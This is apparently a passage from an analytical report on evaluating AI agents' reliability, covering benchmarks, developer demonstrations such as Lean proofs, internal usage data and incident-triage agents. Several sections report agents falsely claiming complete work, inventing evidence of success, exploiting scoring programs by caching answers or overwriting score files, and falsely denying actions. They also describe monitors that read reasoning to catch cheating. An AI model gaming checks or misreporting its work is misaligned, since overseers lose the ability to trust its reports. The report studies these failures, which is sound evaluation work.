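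Agreement between repeated runs isn't an independent check either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes Mehta's analysis of 1,750 runs on 50 tasks. One model submitted an answer every time but solved only 44% of the tasks. It often gave the same wrong answer confidently from run to run, and a vote among those runs would have confirmed the error.

Letting the agent retry until it passes makes a faulty check much less useful. In the earlier mix of 100 tasks, the agent always solves 30, has an even chance on 32, and never solves the other 38. Suppose it can try each task up to ten times, and the check has a 20% chance of passing each wrong attempt. The check then has an 89% chance of accepting a wrong answer on a task the agent can't solve (1 − 0.8^10). The company ends up with about 57 right results and 39 wrong ones, so only 59% of the accepted results are right, compared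 with 81% after one attempt each. Retrying still looks better on a dashboard that counts completed tasks, because 96 appear complete.

### False reports of success

The agent's report of what it did after these checks is often wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, for example to look for security problems or decide whether a payment service was ready for release. All the files fitted in the context window. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

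In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading, because it either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The table gives percentages of all runs:

| Model | Read something from every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
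| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Grok-4.6 made few explicit false claims, but it usually left readers to assume that it had read everything. Agents that wrongly reported a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file. Agents read more files when they were required to use sub-agents, but most of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

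Agents' reports on their work are often wrong in ordinary use too. Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 435 work reports from recorded sessions between developers and agents, and found a false or unsupported claim in 37%. They also found that, of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a developer objected, 69% overstated the agent's success. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and almost 13 minutes of the agent's working time.

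The rate is higher on hard tasks. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the agent reported completion without naming any gap in 52% of the steps it failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder, and four agents declared nearly every run finished, although 54–85% of those runs had failed. In one run, the website gave a forged message that it had accepted a product return, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped without checking the order's status. These tests were difficult on purpose, so the percentages don't apply to everyday work.

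In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done, which is another reason to check an agent's account against outside evidence.

Often the best way to check an agent's report is to compare it with the run log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this for each claim in a report. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing faithful and unfaithful reports. The detector uses GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Both methods did far better than the code reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, probably because it is easier to find out whether an agent ran a command than whether its code is right. A faithful report can still describe a bad repair, so this check can't replace the others.

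### Reward hacking

Some agents also exploit the scoring. On long tasks, an agent has more time to explore the machine it works on and is more likely to run out of honest ways to make progress. Smyth and colleagues note that METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks.

Zeng and colleagues looked for exploits in early versions of their own scoring programs. In a task that asked for faster encryption code, a program could appear to run 194 times as fast by storing the answers to inputs it had already seen, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The scoring program now changes the inputs on every timed call. In another task, a background process could overwrite the file that held the score, so the score now goes through a channel that the agent can't write to. The scoring programs also rebuild the agent's software from its source code and run it without permission to read the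 expected answers. The team searched for these exploits deliberately, so the findings don't show how often agents use them.

Measured rates depend on what evaluators count. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, mostly by 2025 models, 26% of the agents invented evidence of success, usually once the run could no longer succeed. Logs from Owen and Bye's experiment show that both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that their repeated training runs would inflate the results. The file reviews give a broader figure for recent models: in 36% of runs, an evaluator who read only the final report would have wrongly credited the agent with a complete review.

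METR flags suspicious runs for human review, and the model's written reasoning can be especially informative. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR also concluded that models knew the cheating went against what users wanted. In a related experiment, METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning nearly always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that it had used the clue. An exploit that requires no reasoning could be harder to detect this way.

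Evaluators then have to correct the score. Suppose an agent passes four of six runs at a task but overwrote the score file in one of those four. Its success rate is 67% if nobody notices, 60% if the evaluators drop that run, and 50% if they count it as a failure. Dropping the run favors an agent that cheats mainly when it can't do the task, so counting it as a failure is usually fairer. If the instructions were unclear and a person might also have thought the shortcut was allowed, the evaluators may need to correct the task and run it again.

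## Demonstrations and usage records from AI developers

AI developers also publish evidence about long runs. Sometimes they announce a finished project, such as a proof or a factoring record, and explain how agents produced it. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the work their staff give them. The finished projects show the most that agents have achieved. The internal records are closer to everyday work, but they depend on how each company scores its agents' work.

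### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when the exponent n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Anthropic's agents had to rewrite a simplified version of that proof in Lean, which requires every step, including those that mathematicians skip as obvious. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a community project to do the same, which mathematicians expected to take years.

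The agents worked from August 7 to 17, 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the agents, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking them to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon.

The most important human help came before the successful run. Anthropic says several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of how theorem statements depend on one another. Agents use the graph to choose what to prove next, so they don't lose the plan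 when a context window fills up. The platform also includes a plain-language description of each theorem, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, for example, an agent dropped its planned proof after another pointed out that one of its claims was wrong. The agents were worse at predicting how long their work would take. One agent estimated that a lemma would take "days", but it depended on a theorem that the project had expected to take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening.

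The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, of which 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. It builds on Lean's main library, Mathlib, and adapts 106 files from two earlier projects. Lean accepted the proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. Anthropic also ran two external checkers, and one of them confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib.

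Extra checkers are useful because Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a tiny fake proof of the same theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. An independently written checker is much less likely to have the same bug.

Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant for the same work, reviewed Anthropic's proof and called it an extraordinary achievement. But he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it because the theorem was already known to be true, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The proof is strong evidence about how well agents can formalize an existing argument.

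### A larger proof and two factored numbers

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. A finite group is a set of symmetries, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all the others. According to Scientific American, the human proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages in hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors.

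Axiom Math reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to finish a machine-checked proof based on published arguments. The work exposed errors in those arguments, most of them minor. The agents or the staff had to find a way around each error before the checker would accept the proof, so the work required more than transcription. Because the staff directed the agents, the 24 days don't measure what the agents could do alone.

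The factoring records of September 2026 depended much more on computing power. RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, published to test how hard such numbers are to factor. Their names are confusing because some give the number of decimal digits and others the number of bits, as the mathematician John D. Cook explains in *New RSA number factored*. RSA-250, which has 250 digits, or 829 bits, had been the record since 2020. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260 (862 bits) with its Devin agent on September 3, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 (896 bits) with Claude on September 19.

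PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) prints the larger factor of RSA-260, and anyone can check that it divides RSA-260 with no remainder. This check doesn't depend on how the factor was found, so nobody has to trust the agent.

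The factors don't show how much of the achievement was the agents' own. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) puts the earlier record at about 2,700 core-years, meaning the work of 2,700 processor cores for a year. For the number field sieve, the method behind that record, mathematicians estimate that the work needed to factor a number N grows in proportion to:

exp((64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

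By this formula, RSA-260 needs about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, or roughly 7,000 core-years with the software and processors of 2020. RSA-896 needs about 6.7 times as much, or roughly 18,000 core-years. Few people have access to that many idle machines, whether or not they use an agent. Isolating the agents' contribution would require knowing how long a skilled GPU programmer would have taken to adapt the same software.

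### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration proves that agents can complete a project, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are to succeed at the next one. If agents have formalized a 129-page proof in 11 days, then compounding errors do not make failure inevitable in runs of that size.

People mostly announce successes. If 20 teams each try a project with a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9^20), and the public may hear only about that one. Anthropic was unusually open about its failed attempts, which contributed about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof. That figure measures how much of the failed work was reusable, not how much work failed.

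Reported costs are often incomplete too. Anthropic says the successful run used about six billion output tokens. At an assumed price of $50 per million, those tokens would cost $300,000, excluding input tokens, earlier attempts and the researchers' time on the platform.

The proofs are unlikely to be luck, because there have been several. A larger team of agents repeated the Fermat proof in just over a day, although it started with some of the lemmas. Anthropic's researchers also used three ordinary Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. Agents can evidently do this kind of work reliably enough for people to plan around it.

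It is unclear how far this success extends to other work, because all these projects had a precise goal and a result that a program could confirm. For the proofs, the agents also had a published argument to follow and a checker that accepted or rejected each step. An engineer investigating the checkout failure has none of these advantages. Work with precise goals and checkable results is also the easiest to train models on, as Newsroom America notes, so agents are probably at their best on these projects.

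Results that have not been fully formally checked need more care. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on October 6, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI publishes its corrections, so readers can see some of the failures.

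### How OpenAI scores its researchers' tasks

Usage records avoid some of these problems because they cover thousands of ordinary tasks that nobody chose for an announcement. The most detailed come from OpenAI, which published *Research acceleration* (2026) on September 6 and a second report with the same main title on November 18.

For the September report, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced using a taxonomy from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results, and communicating them. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share.

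To measure success, OpenAI groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need. A classifier, which is an AI agent, then judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI describes the classifier only in outline. In the checkout example, the classifier might find that the engineer merged the repair and that the errors stopped. If the engineer closed the session without comment, it might not be able to tell whether the task succeeded.

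OpenAI's September success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could change the results substantially. If agents succeeded on 46% of the tasks with a clear outcome, and a third of all tasks had no clear outcome, the success rate over all tasks could be anywhere from 31% (if every uncertain task failed) to 64% (if every one succeeded). OpenAI also leaves out points on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so rare kinds of work are missing. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

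The classifier can also be wrong. If it mislabeled 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a measured success rate of 46% would correspond to a true rate of 45%, but a measured 13% would correspond to only about 4%. Low success rates are therefore the least certain. A classifier that relied on the agent's final message would probably overcount successes, since agents' reports on their work often contain false claims.

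### Success rates and interventions

The November report gives estimates of how often agents finished a task without an intervention, meaning a correction or instruction that a person gives during the run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes them:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
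| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so these figures don't continue the series in the September report.

Success also depended on the type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for model inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). One plausible reason is that a monitoring agent only has to recognize and report a problem, while serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. A manager who relied on the 46% average for both would supervise agents too closely on monitoring tasks and too little on inference and serving code.

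Agents can finish many tasks with help that they can't finish alone. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If agents completed 70 of 100 such tasks but needed help with 40 of those 70, their unaided success rate would be 30%. The number of interventions doesn't measure how much work the help took, since an intervention can be a one-line hint or an hour of debugging.

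Interventions may also make agents look less capable than they are. A researcher watching a run may correct a mistake that the agent would soon have found itself. OpenAI would have to leave some runs alone to find out how often this happens.

In September OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes working under human direction, an agent can meet it and still fail to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided.

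### Troubleshooting and spending

OpenAI staff report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the internal systems on which researchers run experiments. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels have also declined. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone.

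This evidence is indirect, because attendance could also have fallen if the infrastructure had become more reliable or its documentation had improved. But it has an advantage over a classifier, because a researcher whose experiment is still broken after an agent's repair has good reason to ask a person for help. A lasting fall in requests therefore suggests that many of the repairs work. OpenAI could strengthen the case by publishing how often researchers ask for human help after an agent has tried.

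Researchers are also using far more AI than they did at the start of the year. The table shows the value of their daily use at the list prices outside customers pay. EconoTimes gives the October figures and the growth since September, and the September figures are calculated from these.

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | about $1,480 | $2,400 |
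| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |

At METR's rate of $150 an hour for skilled labor, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the median researcher's AI use in October cost as much at list prices as two extra people's time. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. More spending doesn't necessarily mean more work, because OpenAI says the increase reflects more expensive models and changes in how models and scaffolds behave, as well as more activity. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, estimated from OpenAI's chart that the median was roughly $150 a day in June. Willison's best guess is that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

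Agent running time also rose. It averaged 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August and 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Running time includes hours spent on failed approaches as well as successful ones.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued these tools. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent considered three months with the best agents worth losing 40% of the team's staff. The trade was hypothetical, so the answer reflects enthusiasm more than measured value. In interviews, researchers still criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

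### How changing delegation affects the trend

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Suppose researchers delegated only the two types of work with published success rates, monitoring (79%) and serving code (25%). If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

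This may well explain part of the increase, because monitoring was among the categories that grew most noticeably between January and August. Researchers also learn which tasks agents can do and how to describe those tasks. This benefits the company, but the benefit comes from the researchers rather than the agents.

The success rate can also stay flat or fall as agents improve, because people trust them with harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by human time removes some of the effect of harder work on the success rate, but a three-hour task in October could still be messier than a three-hour task in March.

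The simplest way to separate the two would be to keep a few hundred tasks from March, with the code as it was then, and give them to each new model. If the October models succeeded on 46% of the March tasks, delegation would not explain the rise.

### The gap between benchmark and internal horizons

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author who had already argued against a sudden takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), used these records to argue that time-horizon charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. In November, Naam compared benchmark horizons with internal data from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A second comparison gave ratios of 133 and 177.

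Each ratio divides an estimate of the time horizon METR's test would show by the length of internal task at which the company's agents succeed 80% of the time. The estimate is converted from a model's score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. For the strongest models on September 1, it is 26.7 hours at 80% success. Dividing this by OpenAI's ratio of 133 gives an internal task length of about 12 minutes, and dividing it by Google's ratio of 177 gives about 9 minutes.

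OpenAI's published success rates give a similar result. A rough calculation can treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and fit METR's curve to the October rates:

β = [ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65)] / ln 2 ≈ 0.66

50% horizon = 2.8 hours × (0.46/0.54)^(1/0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

80% horizon = 2.2 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.66) ≈ 16 minutes

Naam's figure for OpenAI is therefore reasonable, but it depends on extrapolation, because the data in this calculation come from tasks of two to eight hours and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

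The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is a much bigger extrapolation. METR's own November tests found horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, but Naam assumes nearly the same length at 80%. An 80% horizon is usually far shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was one-twelfth of the 50% horizon by METR's standard method, and between a quarter and a fifth when failures on very short tasks were ignored. Applying those proportions to 27 hours gives 80% horizons of about 2 and 6 hours. These are still 11 and 30 times Naam's figure for OpenAI's internal horizon, but they don't support a ratio of 133.

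Differences between companies explain another part of the larger ratios. The 26.7-hour figure is for the strongest models from any developer, while OpenAI's and Google's staff mostly use their own company's models. When Naam compared each company's internal horizon with an estimate for the matching model, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that companies' trends also differ. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, after which Anthropic moved faster. A trend line through the best models at each date therefore doesn't show the progress of any single company.

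Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates for its agents on internal work, where they may do much better. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in the estimate. The 26% is a share of the work, weighted by human time, so it doesn't measure how often Claude fails.

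Critics also reply that some internal tasks are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete without asking questions. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to this. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could only just reach 80%. Removing those tasks would raise OpenAI's October success rates from 46% and 35% to about 58% and 44%. The same calculation then gives:

| OpenAI's internal horizon | 50% success | 80% success |
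|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October, if a fifth of the tasks were impossible | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

The true share of impossible tasks is unknown, and a fifth may be too high. Even if a fifth are impossible, correcting for them makes the 80% horizon only about 2.7 times as long, so they can't explain a 33-fold gap by themselves. Vague tasks are also part of the job, so an agent that can't handle them is less useful even if it scores well on clear ones.

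The comparison is more reliable at 50% success because it needs less extrapolation on either side. METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's internal figure of 2.2 hours, or between six and seven times if a fifth of the tasks were impossible. METR also measures human time differently, by timing skilled newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code and works twice as fast, the ratio halves again. These adjustments are guesses, but they suggest that the benchmark figure is roughly three to 12 times the internal one.

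Given METR's own warnings about clean tasks, a gap of that size is to be expected. It is a stronger objection to forecasts that treat benchmark hours as hours of real work, such as *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Naam estimates that the scenario overstates the two companies' internal horizons by a factor of more than 100.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. In the rough calculation, OpenAI's 80% horizon barely changed between March and October, but its 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give nearly fourfold growth over the same period. The gap at 50% success therefore widened by a factor of about 1.5, but a change in what researchers delegated could explain a difference that small.

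## Use in company software operations

OpenAI and Google build the models their staff use and can fit their internal tools around them. Most other companies have to connect agents to systems developed over years without them. Several of these companies have published accounts of agents that investigate live failures, mostly written by the people who built the agents. These accounts explain well how the agents work but include little about how often the agents are right. The academic studies are small, but they show more clearly what goes wrong.

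### Amazon's Kiro team

The team that runs the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, uses Kiro to investigate the service's alarms. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* gives the most detailed company account. The service passes users' requests to many different models in several regions. A drop in availability might mean a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad release or a badly tuned alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different log.

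Each alarm opens a ticket, and a dispatcher program starts one agent session per ticket. The session begins with an index of 107 playbooks (written procedures for particular situations), and the agent opens the one that matches. The team says that putting whole procedures in the prompt stops working at about ten procedures. The strongest available model leads the investigation, while cheaper models gather evidence. For ambiguous decisions, the agent queries models from three providers at once and looks for more evidence if their answers disagree. The three answers are probably not fully independent, because they all depend on the evidence the lead agent has gathered.

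By default, the agent can read production data but can't change anything. Each session gets temporary credentials that cover only the task it has declared, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. These limits hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. They interfere little with its work, since 96.9% of its tool calls only read data.

At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm fired because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with links to the queries behind each claim. It had narrowed the cause to either a bug in production or a capacity problem. The on-call engineer still had to decide whether to escalate the incident or have the bug fixed. A strict diagnosis benchmark would probably fail an answer that names two possible causes, even though such an answer would save an engineer a lot of searching.

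In an investigation a week earlier, the agent matched every error to the record of where the service had sent that request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. It suspected that the groups had uneven quotas, checked, and found a hidden bug in software that the service depends on.

In a typical month, the agent completes about 250 investigations unattended, taking a median of 13.6 minutes. Somarouthu gives no accuracy rate, so readers can't tell how many of the diagnoses were right. The monthly bill equals the price of nine top-tier Kiro subscriptions, but excludes the time engineers spend reviewing reports, correcting the agent and maintaining its playbooks.

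The system also stores engineers' corrections to the agent and adds them to every later session. But the software that captured these corrections accepted whatever text was pending when a session ended. Interrupted sessions therefore saved raw ticket comments as corrections, and the agent treated them as operational advice in later sessions. The team now checks the format of each entry before saving it and removes bad entries every night, but a format check won't catch a correctly formatted entry that is wrong. In a separate case, one outdated line in a reference document caused errors in several tickets before a person noticed.

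People make the decisions with the largest consequences. Only they may resolve a ticket or change its severity. The agent can draft a code change without asking, but people must review every one. They also review new playbooks. The team sets a separate rule for each action because it found the agent too cautious about some and too bold about others.

### LaunchDarkly, HockeyStack and Basis

LaunchDarkly, which sells software for controlling releases, uses agents to investigate alerts and propose repairs. Salem (2026) describes three of these agents in *Stories from the Factory Floor*. The first investigates the alert and writes a plan, the second checks the plan against the evidence and can rewrite or reject it, and the third changes the code and asks the on-call engineer for a review. The second agent may do better than the code reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* because it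 can go back to the original evidence. However, Salem doesn't report a success rate or the number of cases.

Salem found it harder to pass work between the agents than to get any one of them to do its job. At first, an emoji on a chat message was supposed to start the next agent, but this often failed, and the whole chain stalled without leaving a record. The agents now pass work through tickets, which a person can inspect and retry. They also compare the stable details of each failure, such as the service and the main error, so that several alerts about one fault don't lead to duplicate repairs. Unsafe, ambiguous and recurring cases go to a person.

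HockeyStack, which sells a sales platform, reports the highest success rate. In *We Built a Production Debugging Agent That Finds the Right Root Cause*, Gündüz (2026) says the company's agent identifies the right cause 92.4% of the time, with a median of 4 minutes 12 seconds from alert to diagnosis, and fixes 35.8% of bugs with "zero human involvement." Six to ten sub-agents examine the logs, recent code changes and other evidence at the same time. They originally shared their reasoning, but the sub-agent reading the logs was wrong about 30% of the time, and the others then looked for evidence to support its theory. Accuracy improved when they shared only their findings.

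In one early week, nine of the agent's 23 repairs were wrong. HockeyStack now submits a repair only if the agent's confidence score passes a threshold, and says fewer than 3% of submitted repairs are wrong. Gündüz, the company's chief executive, doesn't say who judged the diagnoses or how many bugs the current figures cover. A rate of 92.4% could come from as few as 66 bugs.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. Of the 64.2% of bugs that the agent didn't fix by itself, about 60% got a useful diagnosis. About 26% of all bugs therefore got neither a repair nor a useful diagnosis, yet the agent supposedly found the right cause of 92.4%. The 92.4% figure may exclude bugs for which the agent named no cause. The repairs described as involving no humans also seem to include those that an engineer reads for two minutes before accepting.

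The company Basis built an agent, Clueso, for its own engineers and support staff. ZenML's *Autonomous Bug Investigation and Resolution Agent* reports secondhand that Clueso resolves 78% of bugs on the first pass. "Resolves" could mean that Clueso finds the cause, repairs the fault or gives a customer a satisfactory answer. Clueso takes less than five minutes on routine cases but can run for over an hour on hard ones.

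Hard cases revealed faults in Clueso that had not shown up in short runs. It could work around a confusing tool for five turns but not for hundreds, and it sometimes guessed an answer as its context window filled up. Its developers had it save tool results to files and keep a log of its hypotheses, the evidence and the explanations it had ruled out. It must also produce a timeline with evidence for each event before it can finish.

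| Company | Reported success | Cases | Who judged success | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Kiro) | no rate | about 250 a month | not stated | sells Kiro |
| LaunchDarkly | no rate | not stated | an agent checks the plan and an engineer reviews the repair | sells release software and is promoting AI tools |
| HockeyStack | 92.4% correct causes | not stated | not stated | sells a sales platform |
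| Basis | 78% resolved on first pass | not stated | not stated | internal tool; ZenML sells software for running AI systems |

Many of these investigations last only minutes. Instacart's *Blueberry* describes another agent that explains alerts in about three minutes, thousands of times a month. Gündüz says the bugs HockeyStack's agent now diagnoses used to take engineers more than two hours, so some may be multi-hour tasks in human time. But a four-minute run is little evidence that an agent can stay on track for hours.

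As with demonstrations, unsuccessful attempts probably go unreported, and the failures in these accounts are mostly ones that the team says it has fixed.

### Academic studies of live failures

Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, studied Claude Code's work on eight database incidents in ten days, in a system that a large technology company uses to send marketing messages to customers. The agent mostly used a DeepSeek model, with Claude Opus handling about 17% of calls. Pinto was not selling an agent, but worked at the company, directed the agent and classified its mistakes alone.

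Five of the incidents depended on several processes using the database at the same time, and in all five the agent's first diagnosis or repair was wrong. When messages went out too slowly, for example, it worked through six wrong explanations over several days before finding that a setting capped how much work the system could retry at once. It did better on the other three incidents, although one repair fixed only the symptom.

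The agent eventually reached the right diagnosis every time, but its wrong guesses slowed the work. Testing a guess often meant releasing a change to the live system and waiting to see whether it helped, and each release took about 12 minutes to pass the company's checks. Engineers also had to know enough about databases to recognize that a repair hadn't worked.

The agent couldn't query the live database, so it wrote each query for a person to run, and the evidence could be gone by then. In one incident, two database operations deadlocked, meaning each was waiting for something the other held. The database server's log had a full report of which operations were involved, but the agent could read only the application's log, which cut the report short. The agent couldn't remove the cause, so it made the software retry after a deadlock. Its new code introduced another bug by discarding unsaved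 work before each retry.

Pinto concludes that missing access was the most common limit. It affected all five incidents with a false start, four of which also involved a reasoning error. This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for putting access ahead of reasoning is weak. In those four incidents, the agent could have found the information that refuted its first idea. For instance, the setting that slowed the messages was in the company's own code repository. A stronger model might have looked there sooner, but Pinto didn't compare models.

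In other studies, engineers judge an agent's work. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents on two real test failures at Westermo, a network equipment maker. Engineers didn't consistently prefer either's diagnoses. HockeyStack, by contrast, found that a group of agents could handle complex bugs that a single agent couldn't. Two failures are too few to show which approach is better, but a company could reasonably start with a single agent because it is simpler to build.

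In *KRCA* (2026), five experienced operations engineers independently rated an agent's reports on 30 randomly sampled failures and judged 79.3% of them useful. The random sample and independent ratings make this better evidence than an unexplained company figure. But engineers can find a report useful even when it names the wrong cause, if it contains the right logs.

Engineers may also ignore a correct diagnosis if they can't check it quickly. *Log-Insight* (2026), which describes another system, found that engineers hesitated to act on AI summaries during outages. The system's reports therefore list the exact log patterns behind each hypothesis, which an engineer can verify in under 30 seconds.

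### Why results may not carry over

The same model could do well at Amazon and badly at the company Pinto studied because the two companies gave it very different access. The Kiro team's agent can read logs and accounts directly, while Pinto's had to wait for a person to run its queries. At LaunchDarkly, the screenshots and traces from failed interface tests are in another system that the agents can't reach, so they stop and report that they don't have enough evidence.

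Companies often have good reasons to restrict an agent's access. HockeyStack protects customers by replacing their identities and shortening the contents of their requests before its agent receives the data, but this could hide a fault that depends on one customer's exact data.

Agents also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. An engineer may know that a strange setting protects an old customer's system, or that an alarm always fires during the monthly billing run. An agent that doesn't know this can remove the setting or spend an hour investigating the alarm. It may also repair a failure in a way the company would never accept, such as giving a program more memory instead of fixing its memory leak.

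Live systems often have several faults at once. An agent may repair only one of them, or blame a harmless one for the failure. Benchmark designers have started to include this difficulty. *SREGym* (2026), for example, adds minor background faults unrelated to the main failure.

An agent's average success rate depends heavily on how many of the software failures it diagnoses are routine. Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses 98% of familiar failures and 40% of rare ones. It would succeed about 92% of the time at a company where 10% of failures are rare, but only about 81% of the time where 30% are rare. The company may also need the most help with rare failures, because its engineers haven't seen them before either.

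Mistakes do more harm in some systems than in others. A wrong repair to an internal report may waste an afternoon. In the system Pinto studied, one fault could have sent customers the same message twice. If an agent turns off a login check even briefly, it may expose data, and restoring the check doesn't make the data private again. Two companies whose agents have the same success rate could therefore reasonably decide differently whether to let an agent act alone.

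### Learning from past incidents

An agent that remembers earlier failures could make up for some of the local knowledge it lacks. University of Washington researchers tested this on demonstration applications and reported in March that an agent with notes from past incidents repaired failures in 38% less time (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *The Long Game*). But the notes came from an earlier run of the same benchmark, so the agent may have looked up the answers.

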